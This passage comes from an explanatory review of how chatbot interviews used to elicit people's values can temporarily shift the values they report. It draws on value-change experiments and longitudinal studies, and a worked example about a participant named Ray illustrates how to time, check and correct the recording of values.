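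A more demanding exercise had a longer-lasting effect. Sharon Arieli and colleagues gave people a half-hour programme meant to increase their concern for others. Participants read evidence about the benefits of helping people, ticked off helpful things they had done, described one occasion in detail, and wrote an essay to convince others that benevolence matters. The essay relies on the same principle as change talk. Participants' ratings of self-transcendence values rose (d = 0.53), and in a separate test the effect was still present four weeks later (d = 0.43).

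Gregory Maio and James Olson's experiments are closer to an ordinary interview about values. They asked people to list reasons why values such as concern for others were or were not important to them, and Russo and colleagues report that giving reasons led people to rate those values as more important. The explanation is that most people hold widely shared values without having had to defend them, so they have few reasons ready and their ratings are easy to change. A value elicitor would naturally ask "Why does that matter to you?", which is much the same question that these experiments used as their manipulation.

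The review doesn't show how long most of these changes last, because 23 of the 25 experiments measured values only around the time of the exercise. One measured them again after four weeks and another after three months. Most participants were students. Most experiments tried to increase concern for others, so there is little evidence about unintended shifts towards valuing success.

Outside the laboratory, adults' values change slowly. *A Systematic Literature Review of Longitudinal Studies Assessing Schwartz’s Value Orientations* covers 25 samples of adults who reported their values at least twice. People who valued something more than others did tended to remain that way, even through potentially life-changing events. Ten minutes with a chatbot probably led Rahman's participants to draw briefly on different values they already held when answering, rather than changing the values themselves.

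### When to record a value

A conversation probably has the most influence on the values a person reports just after it ends. In Moral Graph Elicitation, the chatbot writes the values card at that point, as soon as it has finished its questions. Nobody has tested whether a card shifts as questionnaire ratings do, but ideas from the conversation would still be fresh in the participant's mind when they approved it.

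A temporary shift matters more when a person's values have similar scores. Suppose Ray's usual centred scores are +1.2 for caring, +0.7 for independence of action and +0.4 for achievement. If a conversation temporarily raised achievement by 0.55 to +0.95, it would overtake independence. Caring would still correctly rank first, but the next two values would be in the wrong order. An elicitor could reduce such mistakes by recording the gaps between scores and treating close values as tied.

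Interviewing more people does not help if the conversations push everyone the same way. With 500 participants and the spread of scores in Rahman's study, the random error in the average would be small:

0.84 ÷ √500 ≈ 0.04 points

A shared shift of 0.31 to 0.43 points would remain, about eight to eleven times the size of the random error, so the result would look precise but be wrong about what these people usually care about. The comparison with the readers revealed this shift. Switching between the three chatbots would not have revealed it, since their effects did not differ significantly. Collecting remarks over a month, as Yun and colleagues did, would not help either if people made all of them in the middle of a chat.

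Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the conversation, independently of it, or again after a delay. A questionnaire beforehand gives the elicitor something to compare the interview with, but it would probably miss Ray's wish to be seen on the touchline. A delayed check suits answers like that better. The elicitor could send Ray his card a week later, with no chatbot present, and ask him to change anything that no longer seemed right. If he crossed out achievement, the card had probably reflected only a temporary emphasis.

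If Ray left it in, the elicitor would know only that it had lasted. Arieli's programme still had an effect after four weeks, and Teng's chatbot may have had one after two. A delay can remove influence that fades, but it cannot show whether Ray always held a value or an interviewer persuaded him to adopt it. To find that out, researchers would still need a group who never had the conversation.

Waiting also doesn't help someone who decides during the chat. Research suggests that the values uppermost in a person's mind are the most likely to guide an immediate choice. If the poster with the job offer had accepted it while still talking to the chatbot, they would have had to move even if the extra weight they gave to success had faded by the evening.
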